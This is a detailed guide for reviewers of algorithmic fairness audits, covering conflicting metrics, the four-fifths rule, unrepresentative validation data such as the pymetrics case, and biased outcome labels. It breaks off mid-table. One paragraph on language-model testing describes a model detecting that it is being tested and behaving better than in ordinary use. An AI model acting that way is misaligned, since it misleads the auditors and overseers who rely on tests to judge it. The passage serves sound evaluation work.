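A fairness criterion that measures the way two groups differ will fail, even if other criteria pass. For example, suppose every man scores 50, while half the women score 0 and half score 100. A criterion that compares average scores passes, but one that compares the share of scores above 75 fails. An auditor can add the second criterion, but there will be other pairs of groups that pass both and still differ in some other way.

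Adding criteria shrinks the largest gap that can remain, but never to zero. If the auditor uses the best *m* criteria, which are the directions in which the pooled data vary most, then under standard assumptions this gap shrinks in proportion to *m*^(−*αr*). Here *α* is larger when the data vary mainly in a few directions, and *r* is larger when the difference between the groups lies mostly in those directions. With *α* = 2 and *r* = ½, going from 10 criteria to 20 roughly halves the largest possible gap.

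Real data can require fewer criteria than the worst case. Matsui Smola and Smola needed 2 criteria to leave only 10% of the squared difference between groups on the COMPAS data, 12 on a standard income dataset that compares men and women, and 30 on Californian census data that compare white and non-white respondents. A single criterion built from the measured difference between the groups left about 4% or less in each case. They also compared the groups' averages one feature at a time, as an auditor might. On the income data, this took 34 features in column order, but only 4 when they started with the features that differed most. So it helps to look at where the groups differ before choosing what to test.

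The theorem does not show that every tool is unfair, because the criterion that fails may have no bearing on the decision. If the data include applicants' heights, a criterion that compares men's and women's heights will fail even for a tool that ignores height. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application, but they also call any remaining difference "residual unfairness", which seems to conflate difference with unfairness. A reviewer should keep the two apart. Their framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and it leaves out definitions of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

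Short checklists can still be useful for narrow claims, despite the theorem. For a yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome, a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine every other rate an auditor could compute from decisions and outcomes alone. If two groups match on these three rates, they match on all the others. The theorem matters when a vendor concludes that its tool is fair because it passed six fairness metrics.

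### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when a tool applies the same fair threshold to everyone. This can happen because an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, and the groups' scores may be distributed differently. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose a court's risk scores are exactly right, and the court flags anyone with a risk of 50% or more. Everyone has a risk of either 20% or 60%. Group A has 500 people at each level, and group B has 800 at 20% and 200 at 60%.

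| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60% risk) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, will not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, whatever their group, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. To equalise the rates by changing only how it treats group A, the court would have to flag just a third of the people in group A with a 60% risk, while flagging everyone in group B with the same risk.

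Base rates explain only part of this. If a third group has 500 people at 10% risk and 500 at 70%, its base rate is 40%, the same as group A's, but its false positive rate is 25%. Its PPV is 70%, compared with group A's 60%. The court applies the same threshold to all three groups, but an auditor who compared PPV might conclude that it sets a stricter standard for flagging the third group.

A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate. The reviewer should ask for each group's score distribution, the threshold, and the outcomes of people just above and below it. If people near the threshold reoffend at the same rate in both groups, the gap probably comes from a difference in how risk is spread within each group. If people just above the threshold reoffend less often in group A than in group B, the tool is holding group A to a harsher standard.

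A vendor can also misuse this argument. It depends on the scores being right, and if police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the recorded 60% risks are too high. It also depends on what the vendor chose to measure, as the calibrated score of 0.5 shows. The vendor therefore needs separate evidence that the groups have different risk distributions.

### The four-fifths rule outside its proper use

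The four-fifths rule is one of the equal-selection-rate metrics, and probably the metric that people most often use outside its limits. Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in 2019 and found that three vendors cited the rule.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) write in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with few resources used the rule outside court to decide which cases to pursue, while judges gave more weight to tests of statistical significance. Even when there was a statistical gap, the employer could defend the procedure as valid and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff could still win by pointing to an alternative with less adverse impact and little extra cost. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a ratio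 alone, whether 0.75 or 0.85, if an employer broke the law.

The choice of comparison population also matters. Watkins and colleagues imagine checking whether the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn has a disparate impact on women. The analyst could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some real cases failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

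The verdict also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose 90% of one group and 98% of another pass a background check. The ratio of pass rates is 0.90/0.98 = 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But 10% of the first group fail and only 2% of the second, so the first group fails five times as often. When nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome, the rule can hardly detect a problem. A reviewer should compute both ratios and consider which outcome causes the harm.

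Software can change the four-fifths rule without an auditor noticing. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, but Watkins and colleagues show that researchers turned it into a "disparate impact metric" that compares a minority with the majority. Suppose the majority group has a selection rate of 40%, a second group 60% and a third group 35%. The third group's ratio is 0.88 against the majority, which passes the 0.8 threshold, and 0.58 against the second group, which fails.

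The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. If an employer advances five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8, which passes. If one fewer woman advances, the ratio is 0.6, which fails. The sample size needed to support a verdict is a separate check, but reviewers should not accept a pass or fail that one applicant could reverse.

### US policy in late 2026

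The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, rejected it on the ground that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Justice Department applied that policy to employment in its June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes, and must identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them.

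Other agencies have made similar changes. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but still requires employment practices to be job-related. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC has sent its proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

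The law is less settled than this suggests. Private and state claims survive, and a group of former EEOC officials and practitioners published a rebuttal that calls the Justice Department's opinion legally flawed and warns that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. A disparate-impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court and may affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law remains one of the few ways to hold automated hiring systems to account. Burrows thinks the important question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

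A reviewer cannot answer that question from an impact ratio, under the old policy or the new one. If an audit report states that a tool "complies with the four-fifths rule", the reviewer should ask which law or contract the auditor means. If there is none, the reviewer should read the ratio as a description of selection rates.

### How much the conflicts matter in practice

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few audits require. Bell and colleagues, cited by Dai and Xiao, tested 18 real datasets and allowed small disparities instead of none. They found many models that came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible metrics, and concluded that the practical trade-off is often smaller than the theorems imply.

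How close a tool can come depends mainly on the base rates. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that

selection-rate gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Take a tool with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. If the base rates differ by 2 percentage points, the two gaps must add up to at least 1.2 points, which hardly anyone would mind. If the base rates differ by 20 points, the minimum is 12. Chouldechova's identity behaves similarly. With PPV and FNR as before, base rates of 50% and 48% give false positive rates of 30% and 27.7%. Bell and colleagues' finding is thus good news for many audits, but an auditor should check the base rates before relying on it.

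Dai and Xiao argue that auditors should keep conflicting metrics because each expresses a different moral view of fairness. Dropping the false positive rate, for example, would leave out the view of people who care most about wrongful accusations. This is a good reason to publish several metrics, but it is less helpful to someone who must pass or fail a tool.

An auditor should choose the metric to test a stated claim before seeing the results. If a vendor claims that innocent people face the same risk of a false accusation in every group, the false positive rate is the right metric, and a gap in selection rates does not refute the claim. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that courts may have most reason to care about error rates and employers about selection rates, though an employer who cares mainly about merit could reasonably disagree. The auditor still has to justify the threshold for the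 population being audited, since a threshold that works for one population can work badly for another.

| Metric | Assumption | Sign that the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The groups have similar base rates, or the claim is about access and not merit. | Reliable labels show different base rates, or suitable people in one group advance less often although the selection rates match. |
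| Impact ratio with the four-fifths rule | The auditor counted the outcome that matters, compared each group with the most selected one, and had enough cases. | The ratio of rejection rates points to a large disparity, the verdict changes with the comparison group, or one applicant can reverse it. |
| Equal error rates | The labels are right for everyone, and the groups have similar distributions of risk. | Labels are missing for people the tool rejected, or the rates differ while people near the threshold have the same outcomes. |
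| Equal PPV | The labels are right, and people above the threshold have similar risks in each group. | PPV differs overall but not among people just above the threshold. |
| Calibration | The labels are right, and the score is about equally informative for each group. | One group's scores cluster around its average while the other group's spread out. |
| A checklist of several metrics | The list covers every difference that matters to the claim. | A new criterion, chosen by looking at where the groups differ most, fails and bears on the decision. |

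## Does the validation data represent the people and uses in question?

An auditor can choose the right metric and compute it correctly but test the wrong people. Every rate in an audit describes the cases the auditor tested. Anyone who applies that rate to next year's applicants, or to another employer's, assumes that those applicants resemble the ones tested in the ways that affect the result.

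To check that assumption, a reviewer starts with the sampling frame, the list or source the auditor drew cases from. A vendor's frame might be everyone who finished its online test in 2024. That leaves out people who gave up halfway, perhaps because the test was hard to use on a phone. The reviewer should ask where the cases came from, what dates they cover, how many the auditor dropped and by what rules, and which employers, jobs or products the auditor combined. The reviewer can then compare the answers with the population named in the claim.

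*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) makes this comparison for Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data were about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of the candidates and 47.6% of the city's workforce in the official labour force survey, a fairly close match. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the workforce but none of the candidates in the data.

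The comparison doesn't show why older people are missing from the data. They may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. The workforce is also an imperfect benchmark, since people who use an employment agency differ from people in general, but that difference could hardly explain why the share is zero rather than 15.6%. Whatever the cause, these data can't support a claim about older workers.

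The age of the data also matters. The agency's gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 points in 2022. An auditor who pooled all five years would report a figure that was wrong for both the start and the end of the period.

### Reweighting a lopsided sample

If the sample contains the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions, the auditor can correct it by counting some cases more heavily than others:

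weight = population share ÷ sample share

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 1,000 women, most of them under 40, but half of the women who apply for the job are 40 or over.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| Women advanced | 560 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
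| Weighted number advanced | 350 | 200 |

Weighting lowers the share of women who advance from 64% (640 of the 1,000) to 55%. If the tool advances 70% of men at every age, the women's impact ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.79, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule instead of passing it.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 200 older women now represent 500 and anything unusual about that small group counts two and a half times. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 1,000 women give about as much precision as 640 from a well-balanced sample. A reviewer should ask for the largest weights as well as the weighted result.

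Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the sample, such as Barcelona's older workers, who make up 15.6% of the population. The reviewer can still calculate how much the missing group could change the overall selection rate. If half of the people in the sample advance, and the missing 15.6% could have any selection rate from 0% to 100%, the overall rate is between 42% and 58%. That range is often wide enough to include both a pass and a fail.

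Weights also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, advancing 43% of older women without a break and 13% of those with one. If only a tenth of the older women in the sample had taken a break, 40% of them would advance, as in the table. If half of the older women in the population have taken one, the true figure is 28%. The women's overall rate is then 49% and their impact ratio 0.70, but an auditor who weights by age alone will still report 0.79. Matching the sample to the population on age and sex is therefore reassuring only if age and sex capture most of what the tool responds to.

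### How pooling hid a disparity at pymetrics

Even a very large sample can hide a problem if it pools decisions that different models made for different jobs. The best-documented case is pymetrics, a candidate-screening company whose paid outside audit drew an open letter from critics. Its applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who play like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees. The model either recommends an applicant or does not, and the employer is unlikely to look further at anyone it does not recommend.

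Researchers at pymetrics published an analysis of selection rates across all applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026) later obtained the company's data and got much the same result when they pooled it. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic, 53.3% from Asian and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the guidelines' four-fifths threshold.

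Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the terms of the outside audit of pymetrics, which took place in the summer of 2020, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. pymetrics paid in advance, through a grant to Northeastern University, so that the money could not depend on the findings. The auditors could publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

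Within those limits the auditors were thorough. They read the code and confirmed that it calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried, without success, to get a biased model past the company's checks by corrupting the training data. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote that they were comfortable saying the company had passed, subject to the limits on scope.

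The weak point was the validation data. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group. The equal proportions make little difference, because the company computed each group's selection rate separately. The result depends more on whether the Black players in the bias group resemble the Black applicants for the job in question. Wilson and colleagues wrote that they could not audit this directly. The players had applied to pymetrics's earlier clients and had given their race and sex in an optional survey.

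pymetrics offered some reassurance. It gave the auditors its own study of four clients, which suggested that willingness to answer the survey did not distort the sample, and figures showing that its players came from 191 countries. The auditors also thought their concern was valid only up to a point, because the company said it rechecked deployed models on the people who had actually applied and replaced any that failed. But those rechecks were outside the scope of the audit. Readers in 2021 had independent evidence that the models passed on the bias group, and only the vendor's word about real applicants.

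Bommasani and colleagues supplied the missing test. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They treated each position separately, on the ground that the US guidelines apply to each job. A position showed adverse impact if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant, with *z* of at least 1.96:

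*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group in question, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 200 white applicants and 45% of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75 and *z* is 2.46, so the position counts. With the same rates but 40 white and 20 Black applicants, *z* is 1.10, so the position does not count.

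A test repeated over hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by *p*-value (how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large) and gives each a cut-off. With 772 tests, the cut-off is 0.05/772 for the smallest *p*-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The procedure keeps every result down to the last one that meets its cut-off. On average, no more than 5% of the results it keeps should be flukes.

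| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data on race | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after the correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |

If the models for those positions had recommended each group at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. Only 8.5% of positions showed adverse impact against Black women, a group the 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine separately, but those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications.

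Missing data make these figures less certain. About 60% of applications have no record of race, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it, so the 10.6% is 82 of 772 positions, not of all 1,746. The researchers expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, which is probably right, since some excluded positions would presumably fail too. It is harder to judge whether the percentage is too high or too low, because positions with enough data may be better or worse than the rest, and applicants who state their race may fare differently from those who don't.

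The new analysis overturned the reassuring conclusion from the pooled figures, but it did not show that the outside auditors had misread the code, because a model can pass on the bias group and still fail on the people who apply. The cut-offs may also have differed, since pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while Bommasani and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They also had no measure of applicants' suitability, so they could not say whether the job justified a given disparity.

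### Choosing what to pool

The arithmetic behind the reversal needs only two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 1.00 (the most selected group) |
| Pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 0.88 |

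A Black applicant for job 1 gains nothing from the other model's higher rate for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues give the extreme case of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose totals for men and women match.

Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose one model selects 60% of applicants for one job and another selects 20% for a second job, regardless of race. If 80% of white applicants apply for the first job and 80% of Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. The gap comes entirely from which jobs people applied for, which may deserve attention but is not a fault in the models.

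Even moderately broad categories can hide disparities. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, the ratio for Black applicants in computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, a narrow pass, but 16.7% of those positions failed when tested individually. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an insignificant difference. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, however, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones. The overall figures measure hiring while the narrower ones measure shortlisting, which may explain part of the contrast, so the Barcelona data is weaker evidence about pooling than the pymetrics data.

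If the slices are chosen after the fact, a vendor can fairly object that anyone who slices the data finely enough will find a failure somewhere. The auditor should therefore choose the unit in advance, by asking which applicants compete with each other under the same model and cut-off, and should correct for the number of tests. For hiring, the unit is usually a single job. Pooled figures can still describe the vendor's business as a whole, and may be all that is available when each job has only a handful of applicants. A reviewer should at least ask for the distribution of the separate ratios. New York's official guidance for hiring audits seems to allow merging a vendor's data from many employers, so this check is often left to the reader.

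### When the mix of cases changes

A sample can contain the right kinds of cases and still mislead if positive cases, the ones a tool should flag, are much more common in the sample than in use. Developers often test on half positive and half negative cases because it is efficient. Suppose a tool flags 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity, or true positive rate) and clears 90% of negative cases (its specificity).

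| Per 1,000 cases | Half are positive | 2% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450/500 = 90% | 18/116 = 15.5% |

The test itself is the same in both columns. With base rate *p*, the share of alarms that are right is

*p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

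so a reviewer who knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate in use can recompute it in a minute. If an audit report gives only the share of alarms that were right, the reviewer should ask how many positive cases were in the test. The same sum applies to a filter that looks for dangerous requests to a chatbot, since nearly all real requests are harmless.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in real use as in the test. They may not be if the test cases were unusually clear. Suppose the negative test cases were easy, and specificity falls from 90% to 80% on the borderline cases found in practice. At a base rate of 2%, the share of correct alarms then drops from 15.5% to 8.4%. The reviewer can check for this problem by asking for results on difficult cases alone.

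In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. In evaluations by their own organisation, Eticas, they repeatedly found performance claims that did not hold up once the base rate was considered. Their clearest example is a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk, which scores 3.9 million children. It predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, and about 3 in 1,000 children do.

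The headline figure was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the rarity of the event inflates it. For the same reason, a caseworker cannot use it to judge how often alerts are right. At the cut-off in use, which flags roughly the top 5% of children, the model flagged 73% of all the children who were later separated.

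At those rates, about 300 of every 100,000 children will be separated, and the model will flag 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300, so about 4.4% of its alerts will be right. On a test set with equal numbers of separated and other children, about 94% of the same model's alerts would be right. A flagged child is still about fifteen times as likely to be separated as a child picked at random, so an alert might justify a visit, but it falls far short of showing that the child is in danger.

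The developers also excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The model still scores these children every month. Neither the 0.94 nor the 73% measures its performance on them, and reweighting cannot help because the test data included none of them.

### One hospital out of forty

Medical tools raise the same problem when they move between hospitals. Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics by 2021. Eticas audited it that year for the Inter-American Development Bank, using 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil.

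The tool is designed to overpredict death so that it misses few patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, while 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women died. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its predictions of death were correct for men, but only 39.3% were correct for women. Case mix could explain some of that gap, if fewer young women than young men die in hospital. But the auditors also found a disparity in missed cases among women under 60, and concluded that the tool most often underestimates the risk for younger women.

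Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about this, and that the developer recalibrate the tool and test it again. The bank published the audit, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe is still the only fully published audit of its kind in Latin America. But its results come from one hospital. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own alert thresholds, and patients differ from place to place, so the other 39 sites could have smaller or larger disparities. A hospital considering such a tool should ask for results at its own thresholds, on its own recent patients.

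### Do test prompts resemble real use?

A language model's test prompts must represent everything people will ask it to do. Auditors often use short, tidy prompts because they are easy to compare. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether results from such prompts still hold when the prompts look more like real work.

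Karvonen and Marks asked models to decide whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés from information technology in which they changed only the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero when the prompts had no company details. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. When they used details of Meta, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11.

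The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what many auditors look for. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black applicants would have missed them. They were also hard to predict. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked the leading models to reason before answering, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the gaps, since neither a keyword search nor a review by another model found any mention of race or sex in it.

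Newer models have replaced all of these, and even the fuller prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about any current product. The experiment does show that a clean result on bare prompts can fail to hold for prompts with ordinary workplace detail. A reviewer should ask for the complete prompts, including any standing instructions, and compare their length, languages, attached documents and number of turns with those of a sample from real use. The reviewer can also mix the two sets and test whether people, or a simple classifier, can easily tell them apart. If so, the reviewer should find out which features distinguish the test prompts and rerun part of the audit with those features changed.

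A test's name can also make it sound more realistic than it is. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and use tools. The paper states that each test condition is a single call to a model and that no tool ever runs. In one condition the model may request more information, but it receives none and decides anyway. The results can support a claim about single decisions on invented profiles, but not one about an agent that searches a candidate's history and exchanges messages with a recruiter.

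A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. If the model sometimes writes that it may be in a test, an auditor can compare the rate of bad behaviour in runs with and without such statements. But if 95% of 1,000 runs contain one, only 50 runs are left for the second group, and the model may have detected the test in some of those without writing so. Making the prompts more realistic should reduce the signs of a test.

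### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. According to the law firm CMS's summary of Article 10, the data sets used to develop such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties. The European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out "sufficiently" and "as far as possible" and summarises the requirement as data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", so a reviewer should work from the article itself.

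An auditor's validation data most closely match what the Act calls "testing data", which are used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market. The Act's "validation data" are mainly for tuning a system during development. Article 10 covers both.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Galdón-Clavell gives the new date for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, a vendor that says its test data "meet Article 10" is describing how it has prepared for a future duty. Article 10 also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so a reviewer still has to identify the intended users and affected people and compare them with the people in the test.

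## Are the recorded outcomes right?

An auditor may test a tool on the right people but score its decisions against incorrect outcome labels. True positive rates, false positive rates, PPV and calibration all compare predictions with outcome labels, so labeling errors can make the audit's results wrong.

Labels go wrong in four main ways. The label may be a convenient stand-in for what matters, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. It may be a past human decision that the auditor treats as correct. Outcomes may exist only for people an earlier decision-maker approved. Or whoever recorded the label may have made a mistake.

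### How bad labels change a gap

Suppose 500 people in a group need extra care, and a tool finds 300 of them, a true positive rate of 60%. The hospital's records don't show that 100 of the 200 people the tool missed need care, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor. The auditor therefore counts only 400 people in need and reports a rate of 75%. If another group's records are complete and the tool finds 80% of its people in need, the auditor reports a gap of 5 points between the groups, when the true gap is 20.

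The effect depends on whose need the records omit. Suppose the first group also contains 500 people who don't need care, and the tool wrongly flags 50 of them.

| People whose need the records omit | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300/500 = 60% | 50/500 = 10% |
| 100 people the tool missed | 300/400 = 75% | 50/600 = 8.3% |
| 100 people at random | 240/400 = 60% | 110/600 = 18.3% |
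| 100 people the tool found | 200/400 = 50% | 150/600 = 25% |

In the last row, the tool looks worse than it is. If it really found 60% of the people in need in both groups, the auditor would report a 10-point disparity that doesn't exist. Random omissions don't change the true positive rate on average, but they nearly double the false positive rate, because 60 people whom the tool correctly flagged now count as false positives.

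*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes label noise, which is general disagreement between the recorded and intended labels, from label bias, in which the errors depend on the group. The paper cites evidence that people who outline features in medical images draw the boundaries too tightly or too loosely when contrast is low, as it can be for some skin tones. A reviewer therefore learns little from an overall label error rate of 5%, and should ask for the rate in each group, split between people the tool flagged and people it did not.

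### A stand-in for the real target

Jacobs and Wallach discuss the best-documented stand-in, the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool scores patients from their insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for a programme of extra help, and doctors consider enrolling those above the 55th.

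The tool looked fair when judged against cost but not when judged against illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'.

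Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages are shares of the selected group, not the percentage of Black patients who qualified. The difference matters because only 3% of all patients qualify automatically.

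Changing the label alone would probably achieve less than the simulation suggests, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even so, the improvement can be large. The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and tried a label that combined health with cost. At equal risk scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

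The manufacturer's original choice of cost was understandable, because the programme exists partly to save money and cost was the usual label in the industry. An audit against cost supports the claim that the tool predicts cost equally well for both groups, but a hospital would be wrong to read that as a claim about need. In the opinion piece *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the tool as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and they want auditors to name each proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal.

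A reviewer can test a stand-in by finding a second measure that is closer to the target, then comparing groups at the same score. The second measure needs checking too. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses will miss people who seldom see a doctor, so it could understate the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues also had laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which again showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The test may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that uses a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to choose the less biased outcome in this kind of health-cost data.

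### Past decisions treated as the truth

Hiring records usually show whom an employer chose, not who would have done the job well. If the employer turned away good older applicants, an audit that relies on those records will count a tool as correct when it rejects the same people.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with data from an earlier field experiment on age discrimination. The experimenters had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 US cities. Résumés for the same opening showed comparable skills and experience, but the applicants' ages differed. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

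Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these employers, then had each model call back the top 16% of applicants. Their fairness metric was the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means the model favours younger applicants. They also tried a common remedy for bias, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

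To score the models against fairer labels, they had to choose which of the employers' decisions to reverse. They estimated how much being young would raise each applicant's chance of a callback, and used the estimates to change some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, were as follows.

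| Training data | Labels used for scoring | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
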